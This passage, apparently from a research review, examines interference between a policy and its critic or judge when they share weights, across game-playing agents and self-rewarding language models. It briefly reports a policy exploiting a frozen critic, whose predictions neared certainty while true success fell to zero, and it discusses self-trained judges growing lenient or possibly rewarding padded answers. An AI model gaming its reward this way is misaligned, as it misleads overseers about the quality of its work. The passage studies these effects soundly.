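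This reply is weaker for one policy and one critic. With a single shared unit, the obstacle that Hu and colleagues describe disappears if flipping the signs of some tasks' targets can leave no two targets negatively related. With only two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough, so each best compromise can be reached with some weighting. Language models are far from linear, so some compromises between the two roles may still be unreachable, but this result gives no reason to assume so.

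Having only two roles also makes the weights easier to choose. *AutoScale* (2025), a more recent method for choosing weights, identifies the effort of finding good ones as the major open challenge for weighted sums. That search is large with forty losses, but a policy and a critic have only one ratio to tune, the same one that Cobbe and colleagues worried about for game-playing agents, though the best ratio may change during training. A weighted sum with a well-tuned ratio is therefore the baseline that any more elaborate cure for interference between the two roles should beat. PCGrad's rationale has also been criticized. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that, with several tasks, it works well only if it makes the projections in random order, which is odd if the opposing part of a gradient is simply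 harmful.

### Measurements on language models

Three studies from 2026 measured how tasks interfere inside language models, but none measured interference between a policy and its own judge. (ACE-SQL, a system that writes database queries, does come with a measurement of conflict between roles.) The three studies show what kinds of interference are plausible, though some of their results apply to judging better than others.

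Zhu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on mathematics, science, coding and logic. When they trained a model on the four subjects one after another, supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by an average of 23.1% relative to its starting accuracy, while GRPO raised it by 24.9%. They then trained separate copies on single subjects and compared the weight changes. With GRPO, the changes for different subjects were nearly at right angles, with cosines around 0.00001. With supervised fine-tuning, the cosines had magnitudes of 0.1 or more, and the changes were over two hundred times longer.

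One explanation relies on GRPO's advantages adding up to zero within a group of answers. Suppose four answers get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and all four gradients share a component, perhaps one that makes any well-formatted solution more likely. The shared component cancels, so only the differences between the answers affect the weights. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, so a component common to all the examples stays in every update and can conflict with what another task needs.

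The cancellation is exact, but concluding that the tasks' gradients are nearly at right angles requires further assumptions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the dot product of two tasks' gradients can't exceed a limit set by how much the gradients vary among answers to the same prompt. But the dot product can also be small because the gradients are short, so this limit doesn't determine the angle between them. To draw a conclusion about the angle, they assume that each answer's gradient is a large component in a direction shared by all tasks plus a small remainder, and that the remainders of different tasks barely overlap. They support the second assumption by noting that the tasks draw their samples independently. The samples are no longer independent when a judge grades the policy's own answers, because both roles then work on the same text.

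The theory is most relevant to a system that trains both roles with GRPO, where zero-sum advantages remove the common component from the critic's gradient. This does not happen when the critic is a value function, which learns to match a target number, or a judge trained by supervised fine-tuning on graded examples.

The choice of algorithm may not explain the whole contrast. The supervised runs also used different training data for most subjects and a learning rate about three times higher. The largest loss in the supervised sequence was in logic, which fell from 31% to 9% even though it came last and no later stage could have overwritten it. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the four subjects instead of training them in sequence, supervised fine-tuning improved all four. A policy and critic that train side by side resemble the mixed case more than the sequential one. Reinforcement learning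 can also lead to interference. When the researchers added the weight changes from a model trained on puzzle games to those from a model trained on mathematics, accuracy fell by 4% on mathematics and 6% on games, compared with the separate models.

A second study found a loss of performance even though the gradients were, on average, almost exactly at right angles. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) used DPO to train Janus-Pro to answer questions about images and to produce images, with one shared adapter for both abilities. Over 200 preference pairs for each ability, the average cosine between the two gradients in the 7-billion-parameter version was −0.0001, and slightly fewer than half of the cosines were negative. Pairs from the same task gave small but clearly positive cosines, so the method could detect agreement. But the gradients for producing images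 were about 14 times as large as those for answering questions, mainly because an image takes 576 tokens and a text answer only about 30 to 100.

DPO on question-answering alone raised the model's score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6. Joint training with equal weights erased the gain. PCGrad kept only 0.02 of it, as expected, since there was almost no opposing component to remove. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) proves that gradient surgery hardly alters an update when the cosine between the gradients is close to zero.

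Training one role can slow the other's progress even when their gradients don't conflict. Under the first-order formula, if g_C·g_P is zero, the policy's gradient doesn't affect the critic's progress, however large it is, so the joint run should have lost nothing. But the formula describes plain gradient descent, and Rao and Rachuri used two standard additions, gradient clipping and the AdamW optimiser, that make gradient size matter. Clipping shrinks the whole update when its length exceeds a limit. If two gradients at right angles have lengths 14 and 1 and the limit is 1, clipping cuts the shorter one to about 0.07, though on its own it would have passed unchanged. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which is mostly determined by the task with larger gradients.

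Rao and Rachuri conclude that unequal gradient size is the dominant form of interference, but the results of their own remedy support this only weakly. Reweighting the losses to give both gradients equal influence improved question-answering by 0.01 to 0.04, which was not statistically significant. If unequal size were the main cause, reweighting should have restored much more of the 0.26, all of which separate adapters kept. Image generation didn't improve under any of the methods, even when trained alone, so the joint runs may have been mixing a useful signal with something close to noise.

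The gradients of a policy and a judge could easily differ in size too. A policy may write a proof of several thousand tokens while the judge writes a single "yes", and a loss summed over tokens will favour the policy. The two gradients are less likely to be at right angles, as they were in Janus-Pro. Rao and Rachuri attribute those right angles to Janus-Pro's separate encoders for the two image tasks, and expect more conflict in models whose tasks share more of the network. A language model that writes a solution and then grades it uses the same layers to process the same words.

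In the remaining study, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) intervened directly on the shared parts. They fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question-answering and translation. They estimated each internal component's importance to a task by approximating how much the output would change if that component received signals from a corrupted input. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the model worse at a different kind of task, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks relied on more of the same components.

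To test whether the shared components caused the damage, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the rest of the network on the first task. Performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they report, across two models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The improvement ranged from 2.05% to 84.34%. This is consistent with the damage passing through weights that both tasks need.

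The evidence would be stronger with a comparison run that froze an equal number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any part of a network limits how far training can move it, and that alone might preserve the second task. The reported results also don't show how well the frozen model learned the first task, so freezing may have impaired that learning. For a shared policy and judge, the equivalent experiment would freeze the components that grading depends on, train the policy, and compare performance in both roles with a run that froze random components.

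## What did reinforcement learning find about sharing a policy and a value function?

Researchers who train game-playing agents have tested whether one network trained for both roles plays better than two networks trained separately on the same task. Such comparisons are still rare for language models. The critic in these studies is nearly always a value function. The results conflict. One network was far better at Go, but in video games a shared network did well mainly when its training followed a special schedule.

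### A clear win for sharing in Go

Early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which replaced them with a single network with two heads. For any board position, one head gives a probability p for each move and the other gives a number v for the expected result.

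A tree search uses both outputs, looking further into likely moves and averaging the values of the positions they lead to. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network's first guess, so the network trains on what the search found:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of (q × log p) + a penalty on large weights

Here z is the final result of the game, +1 or −1, and q is the probability that the search assigned to each move. The value head learns to predict who won, the policy head learns to copy the search, and training weights the two errors equally.

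To measure the effect of combining the policy and value networks, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Two kept the networks separate and two combined them, each in an older and a newer architecture. All four used the same search and had five seconds per move. Combining the networks added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, roughly as much as the newer architecture did. A player 600 points ahead should win about 97% of games. The combined network was slightly less accurate at predicting professional players' moves, but had a smaller error in predicting the results of their games.

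The policy, judged on its own, got a little worse. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the 600-point gain to speed, since evaluating one network takes less time than evaluating two, so the search gets further in five seconds. They think it mattered more that training for two purposes pushed the network towards features useful for both. A match with equal numbers of search steps, instead of equal time, would have separated these effects.

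Go is well suited to sharing a network between policy and value, because choosing a move and judging a position depend on many of the same facts. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes a network that was trained only to predict human moves but still developed an internal feature that tracks who will own each part of the board. AlphaGo Zero's policy also has an unusually steady target, because it learns to match the search's probabilities, much as in supervised learning. Most agents have to learn from occasional rewards which of their actions were good.

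Even so, the balance between the losses could matter. When Silver and colleagues trained the same architecture on human games, they cut the value loss to a hundredth of its usual weight to keep the network from overfitting to the game outcomes.

### Training the two roles at different times

Cobbe and colleagues worked with Procgen, 16 video games in which a program generates the levels and the agent sees only the screen. With ordinary PPO, separate networks did much worse than a shared one. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) notes that the separate networks made no apparent progress on many of the games. They explain that the policy's gradient is sparse and noisy, so a policy network trained on it alone struggles to learn what is on the screen. The value loss gives a denser signal, and in a shared network the policy benefits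 from it.

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), the method that Cobbe and colleagues proposed, tries to keep this benefit while removing the interference. It alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, separate policy and value networks train with PPO for 32 rounds of fresh play. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict values through an extra head, using all the data from those 32 rounds. Its loss is

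loss = ½ (predicted value − target)² + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

The KL term measures how far the action probabilities have moved since the phase began, and β, set to 1, controls how heavily the method penalises that movement. The extra head's only use is to let value prediction reshape the policy network's features, which it can do as long as the network still chooses nearly the same actions.

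PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game. The PPO baseline was strong because Cobbe and colleagues had already searched for the best weighting of its two losses. *DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) reports average normalised scores from that work of 0.75 for PPG and 0.58 for PPO.

Some of PPG's gain has little to do with conflicting gradients. PPO did best with three training passes over each batch of play, but PPG's policy needed only one. Cobbe and colleagues infer that PPO's extra passes had been helping only the value function. When a shared network is trained in the ordinary way, the policy and value function must get the same number of passes, whereas PPG allows the numbers to differ.

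In another experiment, performance suffered when the auxiliary phase came too often. Cobbe and colleagues think this happens because each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy despite the penalty. They also built a single-network version that blocked the value gradient from the shared layers during the policy phase but let it through during the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version. The same weights can evidently serve both roles if the value updates come at the right times and the policy has some protection from them.

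Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, went further by using a shared network and limiting how much training either role changes the other. While the policy trains, a penalty keeps the value head's outputs close to what they were before. The value function trains less often and on more data, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to what it was before that training. This method outperformed earlier ones on Procgen, including PPG, which uses two networks.

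The delay also seems to reduce memorisation. Moon and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the value-loss gradients for pairs of game states. A low cosine means that learning the value of one state does little to improve the value estimate for the other. The average cosine in PPG's separate value network fell as the number of training levels grew, and it was higher in the shared network with delayed value updates. So part of the apparent problem with sharing weights came from training the value function too often on too little data.

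### Features that help prediction and hurt play

An agent can do well on the levels it trained on and badly on new ones. Raileanu and Fergus argue that sharing one network between the policy and the value function makes this worse, because the value function needs details of a level that the policy should ignore.

One example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game. Two levels open with the same layout around the player, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. In both, the player should move right. An ordinary PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. The only reward is 10 points at the goal, discounted by 0.1% per step, so the opening position is worth about 9.76 in the black level and 9.51 in the blue one. Nothing on the opening screen shows how long a level is, so the value function can get both numbers right only by memorising which background goes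 with which length. A policy that shares its features may then rely on backgrounds too.

This kind of interference can occur without gradient conflict. The memorised details may help reduce both losses on the training levels, and the damage appears only on levels the agent has never seen. A researcher who measured the cosine similarity between the policy and value gradients throughout training could therefore miss it.

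Raileanu and Fergus gave the value function its own network. Because the policy then no longer benefited from the value loss, they also trained the policy network to predict each action's advantage, which depends less than the value does on how many steps remain. Their full method, IDAAC, adds another network that is trained to predict from the policy's features which of two observations came first in a game, and it trains those features to make that prediction impossible.

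In "Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning", each agent trained on 200 levels and was scored relative to PPO, which counts as 100. IDAAC averaged 163.7 on new levels and PPG 152.2. PPG did better on the training levels, with 144.5 against IDAAC's 132.2, although the paper describes IDAAC as better on both. These scores fit the paper's theory that training a policy's features to predict value can make it overfit, since PPG still trains them that way.

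An ablation on four games supports it too. When the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, performance on new levels fell, even though the true value function still had its own network. Better value estimates and reduced interference between the two objectives therefore can't explain the whole gain. Among six PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those with larger value errors did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence, because more training levels would make values harder to memorise and also improve generalisation, so the correlation would appear even if the value function didn't harm the policy.

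### One role is much noisier than the other

A training step uses a gradient estimated from a limited batch of examples, so the estimate includes some random noise. Aitchison and Sweetser measured this noise on three Atari games, using separate networks for the policy and the value function. They divided the length of the noise by the length of the true gradient. By the end of training, this ratio was 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value function, making it 12.6 times as high for the policy.

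Averaging over a batch divides the noise by the square root of the batch size. The policy's ratio would still be about 4.9 with 2,048 examples, while the value function's would be about 1.1 with only 256. To make the ratios equal, the policy's batch would have to be about 159 times as large as the value function's. In the tuning runs, the policy did best with the largest batch tried, 2,048, and the value function with the smallest, 256, so a single update of a shared network can't use the best batch size for both.

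A toy problem illustrates the danger. One network with two heads, and two separate networks with the same total number of weights, were trained to learn sin(5x) and cos(5x) from noisy examples. The noise on the cosine stayed fixed, while the noise on the sine ranged from a tenth of that level to a hundred times it. Sharing did no harm when the sine had little noise. As the sine became noisier, the shared network eventually got worse at the cosine, while the separate cosine network did not. But with shallower networks, sharing made little difference at any noise level, so the effect depends on the network's design.

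Noise can raise a loss even if the two gradients don't conflict on average. The effects of random changes to the shared weights cancel out to first order, but where a loss curves upwards, these changes tend to raise it whatever their direction.

Their method, DNA (dual network architecture), trains separate policy and value networks with different batch sizes, then trains the policy network to imitate the value network's predictions, under the same kind of KL penalty as PPG. On a benchmark of five Atari games, DNA scored 252. It scored 226 without the imitation step and 195 with a batch size of 512 for everything. A basic PPO agent with one shared network scored 81, but it also lacked DNA's other changes, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. On Procgen, DNA averaged 0.65, below PPG's 0.75. Aitchison and Sweetser had expected this because DNA lacks PPG's large store of past play,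 which helps when levels vary as much as Procgen's do.

### What each role comes to encode

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined what the actor and critic learn when they are separate networks. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how each network's features differ from those of a shared network for PPO agents on Procgen.

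| What the features reveal | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The rewards still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

When the policy and value function have separate networks, the value network learns more about the level and how the game unfolds, and the policy network learns more about actions. This agrees with what Raileanu and Fergus proposed.

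Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent inspects parts and accepts or rejects each one. The policy needs only information about whether the current part is faulty, while the value function needs the number of parts left, which doesn't help with the decision. The researchers conclude that one set of features generally can't be optimal for both roles. This depends partly on their definition of optimal features, which excludes superfluous information. A large enough network could hold both kinds of information, and would suffer only if the extra details misled the policy.

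In practice, however, separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison by Cobbe and colleagues, in which separating PPO's networks made performance much worse on the same benchmark. PPO is sensitive to its settings, so neither result should be treated as general.

The study by Garcin and colleagues also helps explain why PPG benefits from training the policy's features to predict value, even though value information can make a policy overfit. They varied the amount of data in the auxiliary phase and found that performance improved only when the batches were large and diverse. Extra updates alone mostly taught the policy network to recognise individual levels. Their explanation is that diverse data favours the part of value prediction that holds across levels, and that this part is useful to a policy.

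The policy network gained 37% more information about future rewards, even though it no longer shared any weights with the value function or trained on value prediction. Garcin and colleagues found that the agent had begun to visit situations that contained more of this information, while the network was no better at extracting it from its observations. The value function's estimates help determine which actions training reinforces. This steered the agent towards data that suited the value function's own learning, and usually made performance worse.

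### Value functions for language models

Most agents in the game studies started from random weights. A language model starts with features learned from large amounts of text, which a value function's gradient can improve less and damage more. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used separate policy and value networks for PPO so that early value updates would not partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. In a similar setting, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) reports that the policy and value function worked better with different learning rates, and that the value function needed a few iterations to become accurate enough not to mislead the policy.

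In the most direct comparison, Santacroce and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO twice, once with one adapter shared by the policy and value function and once with a separate adapter for each. GPT-4 compared answers from the two resulting models and three others on four datasets. The average win rate was 55.5% with separate adapters and 46.5% with a shared one, which was below the 48.5% of the model both runs started from. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 52.3% with separate adapters and 47.5% with a shared one.

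The gap was 18 points on summaries, but the single adapter was slightly ahead on a set of general assistant questions. The single adapter also had only half as many trainable weights. On the hardest dataset it led the model to repeat its answers, but so did ordinary PPO with separate models, which points to PPO's general instability. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that sharing amplified this instability, but they did not measure the gradients. Sharing probably did harm in these runs, but it is uncertain how much of the loss came from interference.

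Sharing is still attractive because it saves computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, of the model arrangements it compares, only sharing reduces the total work of PPO. Several recent systems compromise by letting the value head read the policy's features but not change them. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does this for multi-turn language-model agents. *ADAPT* (2026) does it for a robot navigator built on a multimodal language model, explaining that full sharing can cause interference, especially while the value function is still adjusting to the scale of the rewards.

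Sometimes the policy's gradient is the one to block. *FoAViS* (2026) describes a vision system that learns where to look in an image and what the image shows. It has a recognition role instead of a critic, but the problem is similar. When the policy's gradient reached the shared layers, recognition got worse. Follow-up tests showed that the cause was unlikely to be poorer choices of where to look, gradient clipping or the optimiser's state, which leaves the policy's gradient itself. This is unsurprising given how noisy policy gradients were in the Atari experiments.

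Developers still use separate networks for the two roles when they have enough compute. *T1* (2026) trains an agent of 122 billion parameters with a second network of the same size as its value function, and warms up the value function before the first policy update. The critic may not need to be so large. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a value function of 0.6 billion parameters improved a policy of 8 billion, though less than a full-size value function did. A group of small value functions did better than the full-size one. These small critics shared no weights with the policy, but their own pretraining probably supplied the features that a Procgen agent has to get from sharing.

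### Does the analogy with a judge hold?

A value function learns from the rewards that actually arrive, so continued training corrects its mistakes. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a policy trained directly to raise the prediction of a critic, which learned from a verifier's verdicts. When the critic stopped learning, its predictions rose almost to certainty while the policy's true success rate on the same problems fell to zero. A live critic was safer than a frozen one because it kept learning from an outside check. A judge that learns only from its own verdicts has no such check, so the games studies don't show that letting it change is safe.

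The two critics also differ in where they sit in the network. A value head reads the same internal state from which the policy picks its next action, so both roles rely on the same features at the same time. A judge reads a finished answer under a different prompt, so the network may process it differently, which could reduce interference. But the judge, unlike a value head, shares the policy's output layer, so an update that changes how readily the model writes "yes" in its answers may also change its verdicts. None of these studies tested which effect is larger.

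The popular compromise of blocking the critic's gradient from the shared layers doesn't transfer to a prompted judge. A value function still has its own head, which can keep adjusting as the policy changes the features beneath it. A judge that shares all its weights with the policy would stop learning but still drift with the policy's updates, so it would first need a head or an adapter of its own.

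The penalties used by PPG and by Moon and colleagues transfer more easily. One could penalise changes in the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers while training the policy, and changes in the policy's answers while training the judge. Some systems with a generator and a verifier follow the same idea by training the two roles in turn. Penalising changes in the judge's verdicts would preserve its mistakes as well as its skills, so the judge would still need separate phases to learn from reliable labels.

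The ratio of 12.6 between the noise levels comes from Atari and shouldn't be assumed to hold elsewhere. If a judge learns from labelled examples, its gradient may be much steadier than the policy's, but if it learns by reinforcement learning, its gradient could be just as noisy. Anyone training both roles in one network can measure both noise levels, and should at least consider separate batch sizes and learning rates.

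The argument about harmful features is probably weaker for judges. The length of a Ninja level is irrelevant to the next move, but learning to spot a faulty step in a proof ought to help a model write correct proofs. Before their PPO runs, Santacroce and colleagues trained one network both to write answers and to score them against human preferences. At 7 billion parameters, it wrote about as well as a model trained only to write, with a win rate of 48.5% against 48.6%. At 1.3 billion parameters, it did worse, with 43.5% against 49.1%, perhaps because it was too small for both tasks. Both models scored answers through a separate head, so this doesn't test a prompted judge. A judge trained on a small set of problems could also repeat the value function's mistake, by memorising which final answers are correct instead of learning to check the working. Large and varied training data should help,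 as it did in Procgen.

Garcin and colleagues found that a value function can affect what data the policy collects. Of these findings, this one applies most directly to a judge, because it doesn't depend on shared weights. A judge has even more influence than a value function because it supplies the reward itself, and it keeps that influence when it runs on a separate network.

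## What happens to the judge over repeated rounds of self-rewarding training?

In self-rewarding training, the judge's weights change each round, with no outside rewards to correct it. Its judging might improve along with the answers, or it might get worse and spoil the training data for every later round. Researchers have tracked both judging and answer quality in models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their results depend heavily on how many rounds they ran and which answers they used to test the judge.

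### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues began with the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They took two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The first set contained 3,200 prompts with good human answers. The second was for teaching the model to judge answers. To make it, they trained a model on only the first set and had it grade human answers out of five, with a short justification. They kept the gradings that ranked the answers in the same order as people had, which left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

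The procedure then ran as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model on both sets. Call the result M1.
2. Have a separate, fixed chat model write new prompts.
3. Have M1 write four answers to each prompt and grade each answer three times.
4. Average the grades, and pair the best answer with the worst. Drop the prompt if they tie.
5. Train M1 by DPO on these pairs, 3,964 in all, to get M2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with M2 as both writer and judge. This gave 6,942 pairs and produced M3.

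During DPO, an outside model, Claude 2, compared the answers from successive checkpoints, and the researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop. This may have ended each round before the model's own errors as a judge could do much damage.

In one of the experiment's two tests of interference, GPT-4 compared M1 with a model that had seen no judging examples. M1 won on 30.5% of 256 prompts and the other model on 30.9%, with ties on the rest, so learning to judge did no visible harm to answering. But with so few prompts, a true gap of nearly ten percentage points in either direction would also be compatible with this result. The test also covers only supervised training on gradings that agreed with people's, before any self-training.

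The other test measured how well each model judged answers. On the held-out human rankings, the model trained without judging examples put two answers in the right order 65.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. Every model graded the same answers, so these differences measure judge drift, which here was an improvement. The DPO pairs contained answers but no gradings, so the gains after M1 were positive transfer from training the policy. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at following the instructions for grading.

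The improvement in judging was also small. From M2 to M3, the share of prompts on which the model reproduced the full human ranking stayed at 14.3%. Among answers the model gave full marks, the share that people had ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2%. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary because they tried one setting and ran only two rounds of self-training, ending with M3.

Meanwhile the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and GPT-4 was the main evaluator, so length may account for part of the policy's apparent improvement. The judging test could easily miss a judge that rewards padding in its own answers, because the human answers in the test don't get longer as training goes on, and the judge can stay accurate on those.

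The judging examples also affected how much usable training data the model produced. Without them, the model sometimes failed to give a score in the right format, and it tended to give responses a score of 4. Most prompts then produced ties, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The resulting models still improved on the starting point but performed much worse than M2 and M3.

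### A model that judges its own judgments

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues suspected that self-rewarding training soon stalls because nothing in it trains the judge directly. Their method gives the network a third role, the meta-judge, which picks the more accurate of two gradings the network has given an answer. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already followed instructions well, and first fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier experiment.

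In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. The average grades were used to build preference pairs for the policy, with a rule against long answers. If the scores for a prompt ran from 2 to 5, the rule at its strictest setting chose the shortest answer scoring at least 3.8 and rejected the longest answer scoring 3.2 or less.

For each prompt, the researchers trained the judge on the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the gradings of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The gradings with the highest and lowest ratings became a DPO pair, so the network learned to write gradings more like the higher-rated one.

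Over four rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday instructions, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. These win rates are length-controlled, meaning they are corrected for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Ordinary self-rewarding training with the same rule against long answers reached 35.5%, and answers stayed near 2,000 characters under both methods.

The judge became more lenient. The meta-judge chose the grading with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second, and DPO trained the judge to write gradings with higher scores. Wu and colleagues had judges from different rounds grade answers from the original Llama model, so the quality of the answers did not change. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds.

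Leniency alone doesn't necessarily harm the preference pairs, because they depend on differences between scores. But the scale ends at 5, so good and mediocre answers end up close together near the top. The judge partly offset this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asked for whole points. Wu and colleagues still list the crowding as a limitation because it made the judge less able to tell answers apart.

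This rise in scores doesn't require interference, because a separate judge trained on the same pairs of gradings would also have learned to give high scores. The change in the meta-judge is stronger evidence of interference, since no training pairs targeted that role and its behavior changed only as a side effect of training the other two. But that evidence is still mixed, because the meta-judge probably compared gradings from a different judge in each round.

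### The rounds that trained only the policy

The meta-judge also grew more biased towards whichever grading came first, and Wu and colleagues report that this prevented further progress in judging by the third round. They trained only on pairs of answers in rounds 3 and 4, so those rounds are a rough test of what policy training does to a judge. The ordinary self-rewarding run, which trained only on pairs of answers in all four rounds, is a useful comparison.

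| Stage | Agreement with humans, self-rewarding | Agreement with humans, meta-rewarding | GPT-4 agreement on self-chosen pairs, self-rewarding | GPT-4 agreement on self-chosen pairs, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Round 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| Round 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| Round 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
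| Round 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Agreement with humans peaked at round 2 in both runs and then fell. The test used the same human answers throughout. If the fall is real, training the policy must have caused it, because the network trained on nothing else after round 2. That would be interference under the definition used here, though conflicting gradients at each step need not be the cause. The meta-rewarding judge could have lost some of what it learned in the first two rounds, since it ended almost exactly where it began.

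The test contained only 580 answers to 190 prompts, so chance could plausibly move the figures by two or three points. The similar pattern in the two runs adds some support, but the runs aren't independent because they started from the same model and used the same test.

These rounds also don't show that the drift harmed the policy. The policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 32.7% to 39.4% while the judge's agreement with humans fell from 66.6% to 63.0%. Measuring the drift's effect on the policy would require repeating rounds 3 and 4 with a frozen copy of the round-2 judge, and Wu and colleagues don't report such a run.

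The paper attributes the fall to the model's answers becoming less like human ones, so that the judge was adapting to a different kind of text. The last two columns of the table seem to support this. They report a test in which the judge ranked seven answers from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 then compared the ones it ranked best and worst. Agreement between the judge and GPT-4 rose in the later rounds of both runs. The test also resembles training, which uses only the answers that the judge rates best and worst.

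However, each judge was tested on pairs that it chose itself. A judge can score higher by picking pairs with more obvious differences, even if it ranks a typical pair no better. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, the meta-rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 56.5%, 55.1%, 58.6% and 57.4% of the time over the four rounds, with no clear trend. The answers in both GPT-4 tests also came from the original model, so neither test shows how well the round-4 judge graded answers from the round-4 policy, which is what the explanation is about.

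These results conflict less with those of Yuan and colleagues than they appear to. M3 had been through two rounds of DPO, the point at which agreement with humans peaked in both of the later runs, so its judging might also have declined with more rounds. Their starting model, Llama 2 70B, had only just learned to follow instructions, so it had more general skill left to gain than the models in the later runs, and some of that skill could carry over to judging.

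### Checking the judge against its predecessor

One proposed repair is to trust the judge less when its rankings change from one round to the next. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, applied this idea to models of about 7 billion parameters. They found that prompting such small models for grades made performance fall from the first round of self-training, so they took the score from the policy's own probabilities:

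score = log(probability of the answer now) − log(probability of the answer before training)

DPO raises this difference for preferred answers, so the difference works as an implicit reward. There is no judging prompt, and any update to the policy also updates the judge.

For each prompt, the current model and its predecessor both rank the same five answers, which gives ten pairs to compare. If the two models agree on the order of eight pairs, the consistency for that prompt is 0.8. CREAM averages this number over all prompts to get C, and trains with

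loss = C × (DPO loss with the best answer preferred) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the worst answer preferred)

When C is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. When C is 0.5, its two parts balance and the model learns to prefer neither answer. The loss was meant to avoid learning from doubtful pairs, but C is an average over the whole round, so clear and doubtful pairs are discounted equally.

In ordinary self-rewarding training with Llama 3, the consistency between successive models' rankings of answers was 0.39 and then 0.46. Two random rankings would average 0.5, so each new model agreed with the previous one about as much as chance would predict, or slightly less. With CREAM, consistency was 0.73 and then 0.92.

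Accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks of science, common sense and arithmetic, followed a similar course. Ordinary self-rewarding training raised Llama 3's accuracy from 80.2% to 81.0% in the first round of DPO, but it had dropped to 68.6% by the fifth. CREAM peaked at 83.7% in the third round and was still at 82.7% in the fifth. A fixed value of C, chosen by hand, helped less than the measured one, so consistency seems to carry some information about how far to trust the labels.

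Consistency can't show whether the labels are right, because a judge that repeats the same mistake every round is perfectly consistent. Even with CREAM, the model ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. With the weaker Llama 2, CREAM scored 50.5% on the benchmarks after two rounds of DPO, compared with 59.4% for training with an external reward model that also had the correct labels for these tasks. With Llama 3, CREAM scored 83.4%, slightly above the 82.1% for training with the external reward model.

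### Two disagreeing judges in the same weights

A network trained by DPO can judge answers in two ways. It can grade them when prompted, and its probabilities define an implicit reward. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked whether the two agree. They trained Mistral 7B for three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding and found that the two disagreed on about half of all answer pairs. On newly written answers, disagreement went from 49.5% in the first round to 52.5% in the third.

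If either judge were guessing between two answers, we would expect the judges to disagree 50% of the time. The prompted judge was right only about half the time on RewardBench, a fixed collection of answer pairs with known winners, so it was close to guessing. The disagreement therefore need not come from drift or interference, because the model may never have been a competent judge.

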